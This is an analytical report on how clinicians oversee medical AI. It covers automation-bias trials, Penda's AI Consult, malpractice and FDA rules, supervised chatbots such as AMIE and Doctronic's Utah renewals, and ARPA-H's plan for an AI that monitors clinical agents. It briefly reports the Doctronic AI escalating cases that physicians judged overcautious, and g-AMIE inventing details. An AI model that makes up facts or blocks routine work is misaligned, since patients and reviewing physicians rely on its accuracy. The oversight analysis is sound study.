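The same researchers then kept the same training but changed what physicians saw on screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again planting serious errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and, beside each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage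 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That gain is about half of the 14 points lost to flawed advice in the first trial, but the two numbers come from different physicians and models, so we cannot conclude that the remedy undoes half the damage. The true gain could also be anywhere from trivial to substantial. Since the physicians received the benchmark figure and the light together, the result does not show which of them helped.

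Three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average of their ratings determines the light's colour. Lahore University of Management Sciences lists the models in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Physicians were already consulting GPT-5.1, so only two of the ratings come from other models. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is between that level and 100%, and green only at 100%.

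An average can hide one model's low confidence. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80%. If two models are 100% confident in a recommendation, the third model's confidence can fall to 40% before the light turns red. The physician would see orange, the same color she would see if all three were 95% confident.

Nobody has measured the effect of a wrong light, because the trial had no group that saw deliberately wrong colours. A green light on a bad recommendation would look like a second opinion agreeing with it, so a physician who might have hesitated would have less reason to. The standard safety warning stays on the screen under a green light, but it appears on good and bad recommendations alike, so it can't help the physician tell them apart. A red light on a sound recommendation would make a physician re-examine a correct diagnosis, which takes time and might sometimes lead them to abandon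 it.

Requiring all three models to be certain should keep false greens rare, as long as they do not share the same mistake. Planted errors are a fairly easy test of that, because they were written by the researchers rather than the raters. When a model makes its own error, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and the same model may well approve its own answer. Shared errors also made majority votes wrong when students sorted blood cells. Before showing such a light to physicians, a hospital could run it on old cases with known diagnoses and count how often it turned green for a wrong diagnosis.

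### Which explanations help physicians reject a wrong answer

A physician might also judge advice better if she could see the reasoning behind it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for presenting GPT-4's output. They asked 101 American radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 published cases, which included a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw the output in one of the three formats, with any errors left in.

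| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top one | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

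The ranked list did worst, even though it resembles how physicians are taught to reason and should have prompted them to consider alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning did best, partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it answered in that format. This advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though they note that this also excludes the cases where the format made the most difference. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists still gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as they did with hardly any explanation, so the format may have improved GPT-4's advice more than it improved their checking of that advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in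 wrong advice.

The last column of the table is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist who gives the same wrong answer as the model may have copied it or may have made the mistake independently on a case that is easy to misread.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A copilot ran during every consultation, but only in some did it show the doctor possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors arrived at the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

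The 17-point difference estimates overreliance after removing coincidental agreement, which neither the Lahore trials nor the radiology experiment does. The estimate is very uncertain. The odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion were about twice as high when the doctor could see it, but the confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to five times as high. The benefit was clearer. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The improvement in the doctor's first choice was inconclusive. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors without the copilot could not look anything up, and the company that makes the copilot is listed among the authors' affiliations. Consultations with the copilot also took 10.7% longer, and doctors in a clinic would have to make room for that in their schedules.

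When physicians see a diagnostic suggestion may matter more than its format. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. A live copilot that displays diagnoses while the patient is still talking makes it hard for the physician to form a view first.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments and found none. An algorithm could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's output from those of physicians who had not. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if physicians paid the output little attention. It also doesn't show how physicians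 responded in the occasional case when the output was wrong.

### AI Consult, which reads the record after the clinician has written it

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians first write down their findings and decisions, and then AI Consult, a copilot Penda built, reviews them. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They see patients on their own, often with no specialist to consult.

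*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a paper by staff of Penda and OpenAI, describes software that gives clinicians feedback during visits. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The current version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medications. It sends the record so far and a summary of local guidelines to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can do so without changing anything.

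Penda needed many attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. At first the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. Early versions also raised a red alert for every gap in the patient's history. Avoiding those alerts would have required clinicians to practise medicine differently, so Penda relaxed the threshold and reserved red for omissions such as missing vital signs. Penda also had to add the green tick, because without it clinicians waited to see whether a warning would appear.

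NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* gives an example of the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.

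From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. The study compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error, and that most of these errors still occurred with the tool.

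One reason is that clinicians ignored alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the record was still rated red when the visit ended. The software also rated the records of clinicians without the tool, but didn't show them the ratings, so Penda could compare the two groups. After a month, the clinicians who saw the alerts were leaving only slightly fewer visits in red than those who did not. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and managers showed each clinician how her rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits left in red then fell substantially.

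The share of visits in which clinicians triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught clinicians better practice. Clinicians may also have learned to write records in a way that avoids alerts.

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who did the ratings, and took part in the analysis.

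### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

A stronger test followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 Nature Medicine paper by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

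The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral to emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR describes this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a realistic difference would take about 139,000 patients.

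Six Kenyan family physicians also graded 2,000 records and rated those written with AI Consult more highly. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, both this panel and the one in the earlier study judged care from the record, which AI Consult reads and helps clinicians improve, so some of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care. When the researchers examined specific conditions, they found no difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children.

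The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts is the most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to them. The panel rated 91.8% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if all 232 refusals were unjustified, there were at least 484 other cases in which the clinician followed some or all of the advice and the panel did not consider the decision justified.

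Physicians in the Lahore trials risked accepting bad advice, while clinicians at Penda more often failed to act fully on good advice. AI Consult probably contributes to this by showing its advice after the clinician has written down a diagnosis, when the clinician already has a view to defend. Any hospital deciding whether to show advice before or after the clinician's diagnosis would face a trade-off between these two errors, and the right choice depends on whether its software or its clinicians make more mistakes.

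The trial may have hidden a benefit. Nobody coached clinicians or rewarded them for acting on alerts, although coaching had made the difference in the earlier study. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. The tool cost about four US cents per patient and raised no safety concern, although the trial was too small to detect rare harms. On this evidence, AI Consult improves records but has not yet been shown to improve health.

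### Does "clinician in the loop" move responsibility to doctors?

The clinicians in the Kenyan trial kept full responsibility for every decision, and Kenya's medical device regulator had concluded that AI Consult fell outside its remit. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in The BMJ, argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors.

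In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and takes it for a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for delaying a cancer diagnosis if the tool was right. Accepting is safer for her even when she is fairly sure the tool is wrong, and any harm from an unnecessary biopsy falls on the patient. Better training would not change this incentive.

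The Lancet Viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises, extends the criticism from single decisions to whole health systems. A single reviewer sees one patient at a time and may never notice that a tool performs worse for a particular group. In many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that constant human oversight is unrealistic and may add to the risk. The Viewpoint proposes that clinicians treat AI as one source of advice among several, that communities have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

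Defenders of the current practice of holding physicians responsible can reply that medicine has always worked this way. Physicians act on laboratory results, radiologists' reports and guidelines that other people produced, and they answer for their decisions because they are licensed to make them. This gives the patient one identifiable person to turn to. If a developer, a hospital and a clinician shared responsibility, each could blame the others. Physicians might also check less carefully if they did not answer for the outcome.

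Sánchez points out that a laboratory analyser supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas a diagnostic AI supplies the interpretation, which weakens the comparison between them. The reply is strongest where the physician has information the software lacks, such as how the patient looked or what she said she could afford. It fails for problems that only become visible across many visits. No clinician at Penda could have discovered from her own patients how many visits her colleagues left in red or that 4% of red alerts were unsound. Penda could, because it had the logs and paid people to read them. It would make sense to hold the clinician responsible for the individual decision and the organisation responsible for the tool's error rate, its alert thresholds and the time allowed for review. The endocrinologist would still face her dilemma unless the law protected a reasonable decision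 to override the tool.

### Following and overriding AI in malpractice law

In the United States, malpractice law offers the physician some protection, because whether the AI was right does not decide the case. The patient must show that the physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent physician in the same field would have done, and that this caused the injury.

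A physician who follows AI advice that matches accepted practice is in a fairly strong legal position even if the advice turns out to be wrong, because her competent colleagues would have done the same. If she follows advice that departs from accepted practice and the patient is harmed, she is exposed to liability, and the software's recommendation is not in itself a defence. Rejecting such advice in favour of accepted practice should normally protect her, even if the software was right. If she rejects advice that matches accepted practice, she is as exposed to liability as she would have been without the software.

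These rules reward physicians for using AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This limits the harm from unusual suggestions that are wrong, but it also discourages physicians from acting on the ones that are correct, where a diagnostic tool could help most.

The endocrinologist still has reason to worry, because the flag changes the evidence. A jury that would otherwise hear only that a competent doctor judged a nodule to be benign would also hear that she dismissed a warning on her screen. A log like Penda's would supply such evidence for every ignored red alert. Her best protection is probably a short note of her reasons, written at the time, though writing it takes minutes longer than accepting the flag. If most physicians in a field come to rely on a tool, the standard of care could also change so that failing to consult it is negligent.

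Patients can also sue hospitals and developers. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and may be liable for choosing or maintaining a tool badly. Developers may have a defence that closely matches the complaint in the BMJ article. Under a doctrine that most American states apply to drugs and medical devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by warning the physician, the "learned intermediary" between them. Courts have not settled how far this doctrine extends to diagnostic software. Where it applies, having a physician in the loop would directly reduce the developer's liability for failing to warn.

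### The FDA's test of independent review

American regulation also relies on the physician's ability to check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
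- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The thyroid tool fails the first condition because it analyzes ultrasound images, so it counts as a device no matter how well it explains its results. For software that analyzes written records, such as AI Consult, device status would depend largely on the fourth condition if a company sold it in the United States.

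In its guidance on applying these conditions, the FDA has recommended that developers address the fourth by describing in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it arrives at recommendations and how well it performed in testing. It has also recommended that the software point out missing or unusual patient data. A developer can do this quite easily for a program that applies published rules. It is harder with a large language model, because the reasons the model prints are also generated text and may not reflect how it reached its answer. A physician can still check those reasons against the record. She can confirm in seconds that the vital signs are missing, but she needs to know the disease to confirm that a diagnosis is unlikely.

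In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software exempt from the device rules to offer a set of options rather than one specific instruction. It revised the guidance in January 2026 and said that it does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This appears to loosen the policy, and physicians could well rely more on a single answer. But in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated the model's mistakes most often when they were shown a list of options, so the number of options seems a poor guide to whether physicians are thinking independently.

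In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as a medical device, partly because a professional in a hurry cannot review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to ordinary clinics. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and in that time the clinician had to examine the patient and write the record as well as review any suggestions.

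The fourth condition concerns what the software enables a physician to do, so a developer can satisfy it without measuring what physicians actually do. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had the full case, other reference sources and 20 hours of training, and were free to ignore the advice, but they still scored markedly lower when it contained errors. A developer could produce more direct evidence by copying the Spanish study. It would run the software on cases it is known to get wrong, show its answer to only some of the physicians, and report how much more often they make the same mistake than the others do.

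## Medical chatbots supervised by physicians

A doctor who uses a copilot for notes or diagnoses still talks to the patient, whereas a medical chatbot talks to the patient while a physician supervises, sometimes without ever meeting the patient. How much harm the physician can prevent depends largely on when she intervenes.

The table compares five systems on this point. AMIE and its variant g-AMIE are research systems from Google, and Mo belongs to the health company Alan. Therabot offers mental health support, and Doctronic is a start-up that renews prescriptions in Utah.

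| System | When a physician or other clinician acts | What the patient can receive before that |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | Before any individual advice goes out | Questions about symptoms and history |
| AMIE | During the conversation | Possible diagnoses |
| Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply | The reply |
| Therabot | Within minutes, if a message raises concern | The reply |
| Doctronic, once Utah relaxes review | Only on escalation | The renewed prescription |

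### A physician watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on patients of Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which Google had previously tried only in simulations. Google's parent company funded the study, which ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms, checked its summary with them and presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician they were due to see received the transcript and a summary.

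One of seven internists watched each conversation live through a screen-sharing video call, with her camera and microphone off. She had to stop the chat if she feared the patient would harm himself or others, if the exchange caused serious distress, if she saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards she stayed on the call to answer questions and correct any errors. The internist is a human on the loop, because the patient reads AMIE's words as soon as they appear.

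No supervisor stopped a conversation, but supervisors spoke up in three cases. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

A clean record over 100 conversations proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a share p of all such conversations would need stopping. The chance that none of n conversations needs it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

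(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%. At that rate, there would have been up to 44 stops if all 1,452 urgent care visits scheduled at the practice during the study had begun with AMIE. The researchers also switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations, so each model had only about 50 conversations without a stop, which allows a rate of up to 6%.

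Even these limits apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so the results can't show whether AMIE would have recognised an emergency or how quickly a supervisor would have reacted. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them easier to deal with.

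AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment (90%). The final diagnosis was among its top three for 73 patients (75%) and was its first choice for 55 (56%). Three physicians determined each final diagnosis from the medical record eight weeks after the visit. Physicians who did not know the source also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

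The clinicians had an advantage over AMIE because they could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's list before forming their own view. Reading the list may also have made them more inclined to settle on one of AMIE's suggestions. This makes the final diagnosis a less reliable standard for the comparison, since no diagnostic test confirmed it in 52 of the 98 cases. However, in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary.

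Live supervision also takes more physician time than it saves. One physician sits through the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, and then another clinician sees the patient. That is reasonable in a first trial, but a clinic short of doctors could not run this way.

### Holding back the advice until a physician approves it

A physician can review a chatbot's conversation with a patient whenever she has time, instead of watching it live, provided that nothing risky reaches the patient before her review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on this principle, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"). It takes the patient's history but withholds individual advice, which the paper defines as any diagnosis or recommendation of treatment, tests, referral or other steps that is specific to the patient.

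A separate AI agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, up to three times. When the chat ends, a third agent drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The overseeing physician sees both drafts beside the full transcript. She can edit them before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. She is responsible for the decision, as she would be when supervising a nurse practitioner.

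The researchers tested this in 60 text-only scenarios with patient actors. They compared g-AMIE with 20 physicians who had been practising for about five years or less, and with a mixed group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. All of them had to take a history without giving advice and then write a note and a message. Another 20 physicians, with more experience, oversaw the work without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had taken the history.

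| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated good | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

These results probably understate the clinicians' abilities. Doctors normally explain what they suspect as they go along, and the researchers did not train them to withhold their suspicions or to consult by text. A further limitation is that an AI scored the first-choice diagnoses, although physicians' ratings showed the same trend.

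The overseers' contribution matters more to anyone relying on them, and by the study's measures it was small. Their edits improved the appropriateness of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and they usually objected to the editing. An overseer who makes a good diagnosis worse has read the note, so this problem differs from that of the physicians who sent flawed portal replies unchanged.

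Many of the overseers' edits were useful in ways that a score for the diagnosis would not capture, such as adding a missing test or telling the patient to seek more urgent care. The overseers also corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the raters judged AI-written notes by habits formed from reading human-written ones, such as a preference for brevity.

An overseeing physician can read the transcript to catch cases where g-AMIE overlooked something the patient typed. In one case, it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then called gallbladder inflammation less likely. But the transcript gives her no such evidence about symptoms that g-AMIE never asked about. Examiners had listed ten warning signs worth asking about in each scenario. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups, though a good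 clinician would not ask about every item.

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians in an earlier study needed for a full consultation by text. One physician could therefore oversee five cases in the time it takes to conduct three full consultations. This saving is useful but smaller than readers might expect from the word "autonomous". The overseers also found the work mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

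### Checking replies within minutes

Approving answers in advance makes patients wait. Alan's chatbot Mo answers in the chat, and a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the doctor can edit replies or stop the conversation and take over, and at the end reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and Alan excludes high-risk conversations.

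The design relies heavily on that exclusion. A wrong reply about a mild rash does little harm in fifteen minutes, but someone with chest pain could decide in that time not to call an ambulance. Whether the delay is safe therefore depends on recognising risky conversations at the start, but in the Boston study two patients turned out during the chat to have concerns that differed from those in their records. One concern involved pregnancy and the other mental health.

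Therabot's users may need urgent help after a bad reply. Brodeur and colleagues report that staff monitored all of its responses and contacted patients after an inappropriate response or when there was an immediate safety concern. A conversation can reach a human clinician within minutes. Both designs avoid making the patient wait, but the number of clinicians on duty limits the number of conversations, since somebody has to be available whenever a patient is typing.

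### Prescription renewals in Utah

Few health systems let software act without a human supervisor. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States and concluded that healthcare systems sold as autonomous "agents" still work under near-total human oversight, for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. Utah is trying to reduce that oversight through graduated autonomy. In its pilot with Doctronic, announced in January 2026, the state reduces human review as evidence of safe performance accumulates.

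A patient confirms that he is in Utah, picks a medicine he already takes and answers clinical questions. If the AI finds a renewal appropriate, it can send the prescription to a pharmacy for a $4 fee. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that 190 common medicines are eligible and that pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables are excluded. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

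Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The AI then handles that class by itself and escalates uncertain cases. News reports in January described the final stage, when no doctor takes part in routine renewals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since stressed that the pilot is in phase one, when a physician reviews every recommendation.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new lab work or had complications. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information in the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

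Out of every 100 requests, the AI correctly escalated about 19 and unnecessarily escalated about 9. It recommended renewing about 6 or 7 that the physician was not ready to approve. Together, the correct escalations and these mistaken renewals make roughly 26 requests that needed a doctor's attention, and the AI escalated three quarters of them. Physicians would no longer see the remaining quarter once the state relaxes review.

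The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's performance, because the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to decide whether the drug is causing it. If the AI's questions don't bring out such a symptom, the reviewer has no reason to object. Before the launch, Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases that the company had reviewed itself.

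In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, and argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned of serious risks when physicians have no input. Supporters argue that patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine they need. ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history* says that about 80% of prescription activity involves refills, and that the state will track delays, patient satisfaction and avoidable emergency visits. The five-month results that TechTarget describes cover only agreement with a reviewer, which matters less than those outcomes.

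Accountability is less settled than the rules on medicines. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. However, an insurer pays only once somebody is liable, and the health law scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. A physician who reviews a renewal is at least an identifiable person to ask, so a state that removes the physician needs to name a body to take that role.

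### What 250 checks can prove

Suppose physicians reviewed 250 renewals in a class of medicine and found no errors. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A class with a true error rate of 1% would have an 8% chance of producing 250 clean reviews, and a class with a rate of 0.1% would have a 78% chance. Physicians would need about 3,000 clean reviews to show that the error rate is below 0.1%.

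The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they miss a share m, only the remaining errors can break the clean run, and the limit rises to

3 / (n × (1 − m)).

Biro and colleagues measured a miss rate of about two thirds for flawed portal replies. At that rate, 250 clean checks would be compatible with an error rate of 3.6%. The miss rate m for Utah is unknown, and may be lower if renewals are easier to review than free text. The state could estimate it by planting unsuitable renewals among the real ones.

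Utah's reviewers have not approved every recommended renewal. If physicians withheld approval in 9% of 250 cases, the underlying rate would probably lie between 6% and 13%. Many of these cases may be harmless, since a physician may only want a recent lab result. The state therefore can't decide when to relax reviews just by counting how many have been done. It needs a maximum error rate, and a stricter one for errors that could injure someone. It would make sense to set these limits by drug class, since a missed blood test matters more for some drugs than for others.

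A clean run also loses its value when the software changes. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially alters an accepted tool without the scrutiny that the original received. The reason for a change can be ordinary. Researchers in the AMIE study switched models halfway through only to get faster replies. After a major change to Doctronic's system, a cautious regulator would restart the count, because the 250 checks would have covered the earlier version.

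### An AI that supervises clinical agents

Chatbots can do little to relieve a shortage of clinicians if every safe design needs a clinician nearby. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, wants to give part of the supervision to another AI. Its ADVOCATE programme aims to develop an AI agent that helps care for people with heart disease around the clock, and a second agent that monitors clinical agents in use.

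An AI supervisor could read every message at any hour, which no hospital can afford to pay physicians to do. Researchers would have to test whether it catches dangerous errors. By the 3/n rule, to establish that it misses fewer than 1% of them, they would have to give it about 300 and see it catch every one. The test should include errors that clinical agents have made, since the supervisor may make the same mistakes.

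The supervisory agent also needs direct access to the conversation and the patient's record. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on multi-agent medical systems in which agents that rarely invented facts on their own did so at rates approaching 14% when they depended on one another's output. A supervisory agent that reads only the clinical agent's summary could repeat its mistakes. Since software can't bear consequences, the hospital would still have to decide who receives the supervisor's alerts and who is accountable when it fails to raise one.

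### How much oversight patients want

American patients are more comfortable with AI making decisions about their care when a doctor can override it. In the West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults published in November 2026, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could change or override, and 9% with decisions that no doctor reviewed. For medication decisions, the shares were 49% and 11% (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

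Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that offered a choice between AI acting alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. Requiring a final review is stricter than letting a doctor override a decision, since a doctor who can override a decision may not have looked at it.

| Task | AI alone | AI with a final human review | No AI |
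|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |

On these figures, about 70% of Americans would accept Utah's first phase, in which a physician reviews every renewal, and 17% would accept its final phase. Support for the final phase could be even lower, since "ordering" a refill sounds more clerical than deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug. But support might grow if the pilot goes well. In Boston, patients viewed AI more favourably after talking to AMIE, though they had volunteered for the study and a physician had been supervising.

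Doctors appear to underestimate this openness. Thompson reports that 56% of patients were comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, but only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be. The 20-point gap that Thompson draws from these figures compares a share of patients with a share of doctors, and it understates how many doctors misjudge their patients. Since 56% is a majority, every doctor with an average group of patients should have said that most were comfortable, but nearly two thirds of doctors did not.

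Patients can act on their preferences only if they know when AI is involved. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 64% of respondents said a provider should tell them if AI orders their prescription refills, and 46% did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

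## Insurance coverage denials prepared by software and signed by physicians

American health insurers employ physicians to sign denials for patients they never meet. An insurer may require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient (prior authorisation), or it may review the claim for payment afterwards. Either way, it can refuse to pay because it considers the care not medically necessary, and software often prepares that decision. If a physician signs a wrong denial, the patient goes without care or pays for it, and the insurer saves money.

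### From request to appeal

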